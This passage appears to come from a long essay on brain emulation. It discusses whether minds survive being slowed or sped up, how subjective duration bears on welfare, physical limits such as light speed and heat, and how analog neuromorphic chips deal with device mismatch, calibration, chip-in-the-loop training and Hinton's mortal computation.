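If a mind can run at any speed, it can run extremely slowly. Suber imagines replacing neurons with pails and nerve impulses with marbles, which someone carries from pail to pail at walking pace. The pails could be light years apart. A digital simulation can be just as slow. If it computes one 0.1-millisecond step per century, it takes a million years to simulate one second of brain time.

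The argument for survival does not depend on a particular speed, so it also applies to this simulation. Anyone who denies that the simulation has a mind, but accepts that the same program has one at normal speed, must explain at what speed the mind stops. Suber asks what would happen if we could slow a brain down with a knob. The mind might stop abruptly at some speed or fade gradually. If there is a critical speed, it might be a constant of nature or depend on something physical, such as the distance between the parts.

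Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons also applies to the knob. If turning the knob ended experience, the experience would either dim without the person noticing or vanish at one tiny turn. These outcomes are no more plausible than they were for neuron replacement, but someone who accepted them in that case can accept them in this one too.

Ned Block imagined the people of China together doing the work of a brain, and considered the objection that such a system would be too slow to have a mind. In the passage reprinted in *The China Brain*, he answers that we might one day meet intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only through time-lapse photography. They would look almost lifeless to us, but that would be no reason to deny that they had minds. Block rejected the idea that China would have a mind, but not because it was slow.

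Our intuitions about slow systems may still be unreliable. In *The Mind's I* (1981), Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett described the Chinese room as one setting of several dials, which control things like the system's material, size and speed. The man in the room works vastly more slowly than a brain, and Suber thinks this alone gives Searle's conclusion much of its appeal. But Searle could turn the speed dial all the way up and still say that the man is only matching shapes. Speeding up the room makes his conclusion less intuitive, but it doesn't answer his claim that rules about symbols can't produce understanding.

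Whatever notices things in a simulated mind consists of the simulation's steps, so the mind would not notice the gaps between them, even if each gap lasted a century. In Suber's comparison, expecting it to notice them is like expecting a fingertip to feel the empty space inside its own atoms.

He then takes the slowness to its limit and asks whether an intelligent program stored on a disk in a drawer would be a mind. The survival argument doesn't imply that it would, because the argument relies on each state causing the next. This still happens at one step per century, but not at zero speed.

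An analog brain has no steps, so instead of taking one step per century it would have to slow down continuously. The example neuron's time constant would have to rise from 20 milliseconds to 20,000 years. At 10 millivolts above rest, its leak current would fall from 100 picoamps to about one electron every 14 hours, and the insulation of any real capacitor leaks much faster than that. A digital machine can hold its state between steps because it can refresh or correct its stored bits, so only a calculation could realistically run this slowly. Still, if someone could build the slow analog brain, a physical process would continue in it throughout the century, while the digital machine's state would stay unchanged for almost all of that time.

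### Experience tied to milliseconds or to fields

The argument for survival would fail if consciousness required a particular duration or frequency. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that neurons firing together at around 40 hertz might underlie visual awareness. In the fast emulation, the same rhythm would run at about 40 kilohertz. If visual awareness requires 40 hertz specifically, the emulation does not meet the requirement. But Crick and Koch proposed that the rhythm links neurons that respond to the same object. Neurons can be linked this way by firing together, relative to their own time constants and to the firing of other neurons, and the emulation preserves those relations.

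Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* reviews experiments suggesting that perception consists of separate frames, possibly linked to the brain's alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 hertz. In one, Mioni and colleagues applied weak alternating currents to people's heads to speed up or slow down this rhythm, which changed how long those people judged a stimulus to last. The stimulus's actual length stayed the same, so the experiment changed the brain's speed relative to the world. This effect should disappear in an emulation where the brain and its world speed up together. The result also fits the view that relative timing matters, though it concerns people's judgments of time and not whether they have any experience.

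Other theories identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field. A chip would have trouble satisfying them at any speed, because the shape of the field depends on where the charges are and how they move. Very high speed-ups add another difficulty, because the speed of light stays the same. A field that oscillates at 100 hertz has a wavelength of 3,000 kilometres, so throughout a brain it follows the currents almost instantly. A thousandfold speed-up shortens the wavelength to 3 kilometres, which is still far larger than a brain. A millionfold speed-up shortens it to 3 metres, and in a machine of that size the field in one part would lag behind the currents in another.

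### Light, heat and noise

The speed of light also limits how quickly signals can cross the machine. The table shows how far light travels during a delay of 10 milliseconds in brain time.

| Speed-up factor | Brain time in one day | Clock time for a 10 ms delay | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
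| 10,000 | 27 years | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m |

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. In a machine the size of a brain, signals could therefore travel at most about two million times faster. A machine made with present technology would be much larger than a brain. Matching the roughly 150 trillion synapses of the human neocortex would take about 3.5 million first-generation Heidelberg wafers, which have 43 million synapses each. Stacked 5 centimetres apart, the wafers would fill a cube about 19 metres wide.

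Light crosses 19 metres in 64 nanoseconds. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, that is 0.064 milliseconds of brain time, less than one step of the cortex simulation. At a factor of a million, it is 64 milliseconds, several times longer than a typical membrane time constant. Real connections are slower than light because they also have to route the signals. Suber recognised in 1989 that a mind may need a great many parts, but the more room they take up, the longer signals take to travel between them.

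Running a brain faster need not increase the energy it uses per second of brain time, but it uses that energy in less clock time, so it needs more power. A living brain uses about 20 watts. If every event in it used the same energy but happened a thousand times faster, it would give off 20 kilowatts of heat. An electronic brain running at that speed would need 1.8 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, if each of its 150 trillion synapses received one spike per second of brain time and each event used 12 nanojoules, as on the wafer.

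Heat also makes the voltage on every capacitor fluctuate. The typical size of the fluctuation is

√(k_B T/C)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. Speed doesn't appear in this formula, but designers get much of their speed from small capacitors, which fluctuate more. At room temperature, the figure is about 4.5 microvolts for the 200-picofarad membrane of the example neuron and 45 microvolts for the 2-picofarad circuit that runs a thousand times faster. Designers could avoid the increase by keeping the large capacitor and raising the conductance, at the cost of more current and chip area. Both fluctuations are tiny compared with the 20 millivolts between rest and threshold. Even so, they could occasionally shift a spike, so the circuit's voltage would not be an exact copy of the neuron's in compressed form.

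The body doesn't speed up either. If the emulation received signals from a real heart, it would feel a beat about once every quarter of an hour in brain time. Hormones that take minutes to act would seem to take days. Fear and hunger involve the body as well as the brain, so to feel them normally, an emulation would need a simulated body. In the Heidelberg experiments with insects, analog neurons controlled a simulated body.

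### A cooled songbird and a warmed crab

Biologists can modestly change the speed of living neural circuits by changing their temperature, though no experiment has accelerated a brain a thousandfold. In an experiment reported in 2008, Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled a brain area called HVC in singing zebra finches. The song slowed by up to 45 percent. Its sounds and the pauses between them stretched together, but the sounds otherwise changed little. Cooling the next area in the pathway hardly changed the timing, which suggests that HVC sets the pace.

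The finches show that a complex sequence of behaviour can keep its structure at a different speed. But most of each bird's brain stayed at its normal temperature, so the brain did not slow uniformly. A cooled bird could in principle hear that its song was slow, whereas the emulated person couldn't notice any change. The experiment measured the song, not what the birds experienced.

Tang and colleagues studied a smaller circuit in 2010, a group of neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis* that produces a rhythm to move part of the stomach. Three types of neuron in the circuit fire in turn. When the circuit was warmed from 7 to 23 degrees Celsius, the rhythm became about four times faster, but each type still fired at almost the same phase (fraction of the cycle). For example, a neuron that starts firing 400 milliseconds into a one-second cycle would start 100 milliseconds into a quarter-second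 cycle.

This result is surprising because the circuit's parts speed up by different factors. The rates and currents that Tang and colleagues measured increased between 1.8-fold and 4-fold for a rise of 10 degrees, or about 2.6-fold to 9-fold over 16 degrees. Somehow these differences largely cancel out. A living circuit's behaviour can therefore rescale even when its parts speed up unevenly, so a useful emulation might tolerate some unevenness too. But a fourfold change in a few stomach neurons is very different from a thousandfold change in a human brain, and few people would expect those neurons to have experiences.

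### How long does a fast hour last?

Suppose the emulated person has experiences, including a headache that lasts an hour of brain time. On the laboratory clock, the headache lasts 3.6 seconds. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have proposed that when the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. By this they mean something like brain time, not the person's impression of how fast time is passing, which can be mistaken.

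They also ask whether an emulated person sentenced to four years in prison should serve them in clock time or brain time. Four years of clock time would be 4,000 years of brain time, while four years of brain time would be over in about a day and a half. They state their principle without arguing for it, but it seems hard to deny in this case, because a prisoner held for four years of clock time would have a thousand times as long to think, hope and despair.

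Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, argues that experiences have no length of their own apart from clock time. He considers a similar intuition that seems to show they do. Given a choice between two hours of equally intense pain, one of them with the brain's processing running twice as fast, most people would choose the hour with normal processing because the other would feel like two hours.

Part of his evidence comes from illusions. An odd stimulus in a series of identical sights or sounds seems to last longer than the others. But an odd sound doesn't make a flickering light seem to flicker more slowly, as it would if the whole stream of experience stretched at that moment. He also rejects the idea that felt duration is the amount of information passing through the mind, because closing our eyes greatly reduces that amount, yet time doesn't suddenly seem to speed up.

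His main argument is about how experience is structured. He thinks that when we hear one note after another, a single experience represents both notes at once, along with their order. The stream of consciousness is a series of such experiences, each with its own impression of time, and nothing adds these impressions up into a total length. An hour of pain can seem long afterwards, but he argues that this is a fact about the later impression, not the pain itself.

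On Lee's view, a constant five-minute pain and a constant fifteen-minute pain have no intrinsic difference in how they feel, even for one ordinary person, because the moment t minutes into the shorter pain feels exactly like the moment 3t minutes into the longer one. The emulated headache and the original can be paired in the same way, with 1,000 in place of 3. Lee accepts this, but he admits that it conflicts with deeply held beliefs. We would not think a torture less bad because someone later made it seem short. If he is right, the emulated headache feels an hour long only in the sense that the person will remember it as an hour.

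### Whether fast pain counts for less

Mogensen agrees that felt duration is obscure and concludes that clock time matters to a person's welfare instead. He sets aside beliefs about how long an experience lasted, because someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off. He then considers two theories of what it is for time to feel slow.

On one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts run unusually fast compared with events around us. This could explain why people in car accidents report that everything slowed down. Mogensen objects that a pain doesn't become worse just because other thoughts run faster alongside it. The theory also implies that time would not feel slow to an emulation in a simulated world running at the same speed as the emulation, because its thoughts would keep their usual pace relative to its surroundings.

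The other theory measures felt duration by the number of perceptual frames. People stop noticing flicker at around 60 hertz, whereas a pied flycatcher's limit is 146 hertz, so the bird may fit more frames into a second. An emulation could have a thousand times as many frames per second as a person. But Mogensen denies that the number of frames in itself measures how bad a pain is, because a mind with continuous experience would have no frames and could still suffer.

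He considers two speculative reasons why extra frames might still make a pain worse. One is that faster frames could capture brief peaks of intensity that slower frames would average out. Some philosophers think that a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad, in which case a pain with peaks and lulls is worse than a steady pain of the same average intensity. But this reason wouldn't apply to a pain that never varies, or to an emulation with a simulated body, whose pain signals would speed up along with its frames.

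The other reason could apply to steady pains too. Perhaps we are briefly unconscious between frames without noticing. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, then packing in more frames could increase the time filled with pain by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

With frames of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 80, shrinking only the gaps could make the pain at most 5 times worse. To make it a thousand times worse, frames would have to fill only a thousandth of our waking lives. In our emulation, the pain would not increase, because the frames would shrink as much as the gaps. Even when shrinking the gaps does make the pain worse, Mogensen points out, it does so by increasing the clock time spent in pain.

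The strongest intuition on the other side comes from a thought experiment by Mogensen. He imagines that tiny probes record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules. After her death, computers simulate her whole life many times, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that each simulation has her experiences. None of them could tell how fast it was running, so it seems that all their lives must have gone equally well.

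He replies that two experiences are indistinguishable only relative to some way of pairing their moments. Pairing by clock time makes the lives very different, and pairing by brain time assumes that brain time is what matters. If any pairing that works were acceptable, pains of different lengths could count as indistinguishable. For example, a mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second, or the same pain for two. Each moment t of the first pain matches moment 2t of the second, even though the second pain is surely worse.

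This refutes the claim that a match between moments is enough for equal welfare, but not every measure based on brain time. At normal speed, the two-second pain involves twice as much neural activity as the one-second pain. If the two-second pain instead involved the same activity as the one-second pain, run at half speed, a defender of brain time would deny that it was worse. Mogensen objects that there may be no common unit for comparing amounts of mental activity in very different minds. That difficulty doesn't arise for Simone and her copies, because their activity is the same by stipulation. The defender still needs to explain why more neural activity should make a pain worse.

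Another argument for equal welfare is that every copy runs the same computation, since the standard theory of computation specifies the order of a machine's states but not how long each one lasts. Mogensen answers that this is a known limitation of the theory, and that experience takes time. Even defenders of the computational view of the mind add facts about timing when they model real brains. An analog emulation makes the limitation easier to see because its equations contain time constants. But those equations keep their form when all the time constants shrink by the same factor, so they don't show that clock time matters.

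The dispute affects animals as well as hypothetical emulations. Rethink Priorities (2020), an organisation that studies how to compare welfare across species, put the chance of morally relevant differences in how species experience time at about 70 percent. Electronics could create much larger differences. If brain time counts, relieving a fast emulation's pain for one second could matter as much as relieving a person's pain for 17 minutes, but only as much as relieving the person's pain for one second if clock time counts.

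Measuring pain by clock time gives strange results for very slow simulations. If an hour-long headache were simulated in 36 million steps, at one step per century, it would take 3.6 billion years. If the pain lasted all that time, it would be about 30 trillion times as bad as the ordinary headache. A defender of clock time could say that the pain exists only while the machine is computing. If each step took a microsecond, there would be 36 seconds of pain. But an analog brain slowed by the same factor runs continuously, so the defender would have to accept that its pain lasts the full 3.6 billion years.

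## A network trained on one chip: device mismatch and mortal computation

A digital simulation can outlast the computer that runs it, because an engineer can copy its numbers to another machine. An analog emulation may be harder to move, because chips made from the same design differ slightly and a network that has adapted to one chip may work badly on another. If such hardware held a mind, these differences would affect whether anyone could copy the mind or move it to a new chip when the old one failed.

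### Why identical designs differ

Manufacturers make silicon conduct by adding atoms of other elements, called dopants. They can control the average density of these atoms but not the position of each one. If the silicon under a transistor's gate contains 1,000 dopant atoms on average, chance alone makes the number vary by about 32, or 3 percent, from one transistor to the next. The gate's dimensions also vary slightly. These variations shift the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor switches on.

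Larger transistors vary less because they average over more atoms. With four times the area, there are 4,000 dopant atoms, give or take 63, a variation of only 1.6 percent. Marcel Pelgrom and colleagues described the pattern in 1989. According to Pelgrom's law, the thresholds of two neighbouring transistors typically differ by

σ = A/√(WL)

where W and L are the width and length of the gate, and A is a constant for the manufacturing process. If A is 5 millivolts times micrometres, two transistors half a micrometre square typically differ by 10 mV. Halving that difference takes four times the area.

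In subthreshold operation, current depends exponentially on voltage. With a κ of 0.7 and a thermal voltage of 25 mV, a 10 mV mismatch in threshold voltage changes the current by a factor of exp(0.7 × 10/25), or 1.32, so one transistor carries 32 percent more current than its neighbour at the same gate voltage. If the two transistors set the leaks of two neurons, one neuron could have a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the other 15. The effect is smaller above threshold. For a gate 300 mV above threshold, the same mismatch changes the current by about 7 percent.

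Designers can't easily avoid device mismatch by using bigger transistors and larger currents. *Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018) explains that every analog neuron needs its own circuit, so the transistors must be small for many neurons to fit on a chip. Current also flows through these circuits constantly, so it must be tiny to save power. *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment* (Büchel, Zendrikov and colleagues, 2021) reports the resulting mismatch on a Zurich chip called DYNAP-SE. Time constants and synaptic weights varied by 10 to 20 percent among neurons with identical settings.

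Mismatch stays fixed after manufacture, but the chip's behavior still changes with temperature. In a transistor with its gate 200 mV below threshold, warming from 17 to 27 degrees Celsius raises the thermal voltage from 25 to 25.9 mV, which alone increases the current by about 20 percent. Stored analog settings can also drift, or come out slightly different each time the chip loads them.

### Calibrating each neuron

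Each of the 512 neurons on BrainScaleS-2 has 24 adjustable analog parameters, 12,288 in all, which control properties such as its leak and threshold. Pehle and colleagues explain that a converter on the chip sets each parameter to one of 1,024 levels. A calibration program measures each neuron's behavior, such as how quickly its voltage decays, then adjusts a setting and measures again until the result is close to the target.

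Neurons with the same settings behave differently, so calibration adjusts each neuron's settings to make the neurons behave much more alike. The chip's own processors can run the calibration, so a large system can calibrate many chips at the same time.

Some variation remains after calibration. Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) report in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* that spike thresholds on the first-generation wafer typically varied by only 0.5 percent, but membrane and synaptic time constants varied by 10 percent. They attribute most of the remaining variation to the stored analog settings, which change from one trial to the next.

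### Training with the chip in the loop

Schmitt and colleagues then let a network learn to compensate for the variation that calibration had left. They first trained it in software, using conventional non-spiking neurons, to recognise five handwritten digits in images of 10 by 10 pixels, and it classified 97 percent of the test images correctly. When they transferred the weights to the wafer, accuracy fell to 72 percent, partly because of mismatch and partly because the transfer rounded the weights to four bits and replaced the software neurons with spiking ones.

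They continued the training with the wafer in the loop, repeating three steps:

1. The wafer processes a batch of 1,200 images while a computer records the neurons' firing rates.
2. The computer treats these rates as the outputs of ideal software neurons and calculates how each weight should change to reduce the errors.
3. It writes the new weights to the wafer.

After dozens of repetitions, accuracy reached 95 percent, although most weights had changed only slightly. The calculation used no information about the individual circuits, so its corrections were only approximately right. But the errors were measured on the real wafer, so if a neuron fired too weakly, the corrections kept raising its weights until it fired strongly enough.

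Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, used a more precise version on BrainScaleS-2. Spikes make training difficult because a small change in a weight usually leaves a neuron's spikes unchanged, so the algorithm can't determine which way to adjust the weight. Cramer and colleagues therefore calculated the corrections as if firing depended smoothly on voltage, so that a neuron just below its threshold counted as nearly firing. They measured the neurons' actual voltages every 1.7 microseconds and used these instead of the software's estimates.

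| Task | Software accuracy | Accuracy with the chip in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Five handwritten digits, first-generation wafer | 97% | 95% (72% before this training) |
| Ten handwritten digits, BrainScaleS-2 | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Items of clothing, BrainScaleS-2 | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Spoken digits, BrainScaleS-2 | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Spoken digits with varied training examples, BrainScaleS-2 | 79.9% | 80.6% |

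The chip did better than the software on spoken digits. Cramer and colleagues suspect that noise in the chip's circuits kept the network from memorising the training examples. When they randomly varied the examples for both systems, most of the advantage disappeared.

They also deliberately increased the mismatch by randomly varying each neuron's time constants and threshold, with a standard deviation of up to 50 percent of the intended value. The training software was not given the changed values. A standard deviation of up to 30 percent, which is more than the mismatch on an uncalibrated chip, hardly affected training. Weights trained only in software performed worse than weights trained on the chip, even when the chip was calibrated, and the gap widened sharply as the mismatch grew.

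The method needs an outside computer to calculate the corrections, and parts of the network can be simulated instead of running on the chip. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, from 2024, applies the same procedure to satellite images and describes how the corrections can combine voltages measured on the chip with voltages calculated for the simulated parts of a network.

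### Computing with neurons that differ

Calibration is meant to make neurons alike, but Braindrop, a Stanford chip with 4,096 analog neurons, relies on their differences. For example, suppose neuron A fires 10x spikes per second when its input is x, while neuron B stays silent until x reaches 1 and then fires 10(x − 1) spikes per second. If we add 0.1 times A's rate to 0.2 times B's, inputs of 0, 1 and 2 give 0, 1 and 4, the squares of the inputs. Two copies of A could only produce a straight line.

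Suppose neuron B on another chip starts firing at 0.8 instead of 1. The old weights would give 1.4 and 4.4 where the answers should be 1 and 4. New weights of 0.05 and 0.25 give the right answers again.

Braindrop's users write down the equation they want to compute, and software finds the weights. The software measures how each neuron's firing rate depends on its input, then calculates the weighted sum of these rates that comes closest to the desired function. If there are many more neurons than it needs, it can also choose weights for which the effects of temperature largely cancel. Neckar and colleagues used 256 neurons to approximate a wave with one peak and one trough, and the typical error was 2.5 to 3.9 percent of the maximum output, depending on the settings. With 1,024 neurons, it was 1.2 to 2.4 percent. But for a wave with eight peaks and troughs, the error with 1,024 neurons was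 10 to 15 percent.

The approach also works when synapses differ in speed. Their time constants averaged 179 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 54, or about 30 percent. After the software measured these values and compensated for them, a network of 1,024 neurons added up a changing input over time almost exactly as intended. A user can therefore move an equation from one Braindrop chip to another unchanged, but each chip needs its own weights.

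### Moving the weights to another chip

In the Pong experiment on an early BrainScaleS-2 chip, Wunderlich and colleagues found that the learned weights reflected differences between individual neurons. Some neurons need stronger input than others to fire. Learning had weakened the synapses for wrong moves just enough to keep each neuron silent, so their weights depended on how easily that neuron fired, with a correlation of 0.76.

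To test how much this mattered, they kept the learned weights but randomly shuffled which neurons they belonged to. This is like moving the weights to a chip with the same neurons in different places. The network played worse, but improved again after 50,000 more rounds of learning. They had not calibrated these neurons individually. Calibration makes the neurons on a chip more alike, so moving the weights should then do less harm.

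Büchel and colleagues wanted weights that would work on any chip without further training. They trained a spiking network to imitate the internal signals of a conventional one, and gave it fast feedback connections that corrected its errors as it ran. They then simulated mismatch by randomly changing the network's parameters. Its average squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.016 with 10 percent mismatch, and to 0.047 with 20 percent. A network trained with smoothed spikes, much as in Cramer and colleagues' method, had an error of 0.308 with 10 percent mismatch. A real chip could have faults that the simulation didn't include.

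Memristors pose a similar problem because their conductances serve directly as weights. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, kept a precise digital copy of every weight beside the analog one. The digital part added up small corrections and reprogrammed a memristor only when their total was large enough. It then read the memristor to check the result, with at most two attempts. A network trained this way recognised 97.73 percent of handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues report that such networks can move to other chips without retraining, which makes sense because training had exposed them to imprecise weights.

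### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton proposed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that engineers should sometimes stop trying to make chips interchangeable. Conventional computers keep software separate from hardware, so a program or a set of weights survives when a machine breaks. Hinton calls this immortal computation. It is expensive because every machine has to follow the same instructions exactly. If each machine instead learned to use its own unknown properties, engineers could build it more cheaply and run it on much less power. But its weights would be useless in any other machine, so what it had learned would be lost when it broke, and Hinton therefore calls this mortal computation.

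Such a machine would need a suitable learning method. The usual one, backpropagation, works backwards through a network to find how each weight contributed to an error, which requires a good model of how the network responds. In Hinton's alternative, each layer of neurons receives both real and false examples and adjusts its own weights to become more active for the real ones and less active for the false ones, without needing a model of the other layers. Hinton tested this on ordinary computers, where it worked on small problems but was somewhat slower than backpropagation.

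He also proposed a substitute for copying, called distillation, in which a new device learns from the old one's outputs. Suppose the old device gives an image of a handwritten 7 a 90 percent chance of being a 7, 9 percent of being a 1 and 1 percent of being a 4. A new device trained to give the same percentages also learns that this 7 looks a little like a 1, which it could not learn from the correct answer alone. The new device ends up with different weights but classifies images similarly, including ones it wasn't trained on. Hinton suggests that people use language for much the same purpose, since they can't copy synapse strengths from one brain to another.

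Büchel and colleagues' method gives an idea of what it takes to imitate a network. Their conventional network had 128 units and detected a spoken phrase with about 90 percent accuracy. The spiking network that imitated it needed 768 neurons to reach about 87 percent, even with access to the first network's internal signals, which carry much more information than its outputs alone.

### Mortality and consciousness

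Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston use the term more broadly in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They describe living things as systems that have to keep their own conditions within certain limits or cease to exist. Each has a boundary across which its inside and outside influence each other. Under Friston's free energy principle, such a system acts and learns in ways that make what it senses less surprising. A mortal computer in this sense has to keep itself going, so a chip that does nothing to maintain its own temperature or power supply does not qualify, even if nobody could ever copy its weights.

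In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Johannes Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal computation in Hinton's sense. It can't be a Turing computation, the kind that any ordinary computer could perform with enough time and memory. If he is right, no numerical simulation could be conscious, but some analog chips might be.

Chalmers, who thinks a digital machine can have the right causal pattern, would reject this conclusion, and Searle would reject the premise that consciousness is a computation. Hinton's definition also causes a difficulty, because whether a chip's weights would work elsewhere depends partly on what other chips exist. If a factory happened to make an identical chip, the computation would no longer be mortal, although nothing in the original chip had changed. It would be odd if this ended the chip's experience. Kleiner could answer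 that experience depends on how closely the computation is tied to the chip's own physics, whether or not an identical chip exists. But then he would need to explain why that tie matters for experience, and the inability to copy the weights would only be a sign of the tie.

### How mortal existing chips are

BrainScaleS-2 is only slightly mortal by Hinton's standard, because an engineer can read its whole configuration and save it as a small file. Its 131,072 synapses each store a six-bit weight and a six-bit address, about 197 kilobytes in total. The neurons' analog settings and local switches add about 20 kilobytes.

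Loading the whole file into another chip would not reproduce the network, because the same setting may give one neuron a time constant of 10 microseconds and its counterpart 12. An engineer would do better to calibrate the second chip until its neurons match the first chip's in their measured properties, and then load the weights. If the network still performed worse, brief in-the-loop training would probably restore most of its performance. The wafer recovered from 72 to 95 percent this way, after a transfer that changed more than the chip.

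Braindrop's weights suit only one chip, but software can recalculate them for another from the original equation. Wu and colleagues' memristor chip is even less mortal because it already has a digital copy of its weights. A network that learned on uncalibrated circuits and kept its weights only in analog form would be much closer to Hinton's idea of mortal computation. An engineer might still be able to measure its weights one by one, but would also need to know how each neuron responds to them.

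### Backing up an analog mind

If a mind ran on calibrated chips with digital weights, a backup could preserve what it had stored in those weights. Its present activity would be harder to save, because nobody can pause the neurons. Measuring their voltages every 1.7 microseconds, as Cramer and colleagues did, is like sampling a brain every 1.7 milliseconds. That interval is short compared with a typical membrane time constant, but the measurements leave out many synaptic currents and other internal quantities. A mind restored without them might resemble a patient whom surgeons have cooled until the brain's electrical activity stops. Such patients can wake with their memories, so a person may survive the loss of that activity.

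Neither a copy nor a second run of the original would match the first run spike for spike. A fair test is whether the copy differs from the original more than the original's runs differ from each other. Device mismatch could still make a copy fail, because it shifts a given neuron in the same direction on every run, while random noise tends to average out.

Copying would leave the first chip running, so there would be two minds with the same past, and it would be unclear which of them, if either, was the original person. Digital simulations raise the same puzzle. Analog hardware adds only a slight difference between the two minds from the start.

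Distillation would preserve less. A new device trained on the old one's words and actions could learn to respond as it did, but it couldn't learn a memory that never affected those responses. It might also produce the same behaviour through a different organisation, and then Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons would give no reason to think it had the same experiences. Training the new device on the old one's internal signals would give a closer match, if someone could record enough of them.

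Repairing a mind piece by piece might work better than moving it all at once, because training can prepare a network to tolerate some damage. When Cramer and colleagues silenced 15 percent of the hidden neurons in a trained network, its test error rose by 37 percent. The error rose by only 10 percent when they had randomly switched off neurons during training. A larger network trained this way might keep working while engineers replaced a failed part and trained the replacement alongside the rest.

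### Different parameters, similar behaviour

Brains differ from one another far more than calibrated chips do. *Six Networks on a Universal Neuromorphic Computing Substrate* compares the variation on the Spikey chip with the diversity of biological neurons, citing work by Eve Marder, whose group studies stomach circuits like the one Tang and colleagues warmed. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of such a circuit, varying the cell properties and synaptic strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2 percent, produced rhythms like those of living animals, though their parameters often differed widely. Later measurements in crabs showed that conductances in the same type of neuron vary two- to fourfold between animals.

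A copy of a circuit can therefore behave like the original with different parameters if the differences compensate for one another, but random differences usually don't. In another study from Marder's group, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the conductances of a set of model neurons that all fired in a similar pattern. A model neuron with those average conductances fired in a different pattern. Calibrating each property of a chip separately, to within 10 percent, could similarly leave a harmful combination of errors, which is one reason to train the whole network afterwards.

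Similar behaviour can also hide differences that appear only under stress. When Marder's group heated crab circuits beyond their normal working temperatures, the rhythms broke down differently in different animals. An engineer who compared an analog mind with its copy only under ordinary conditions could miss such differences.
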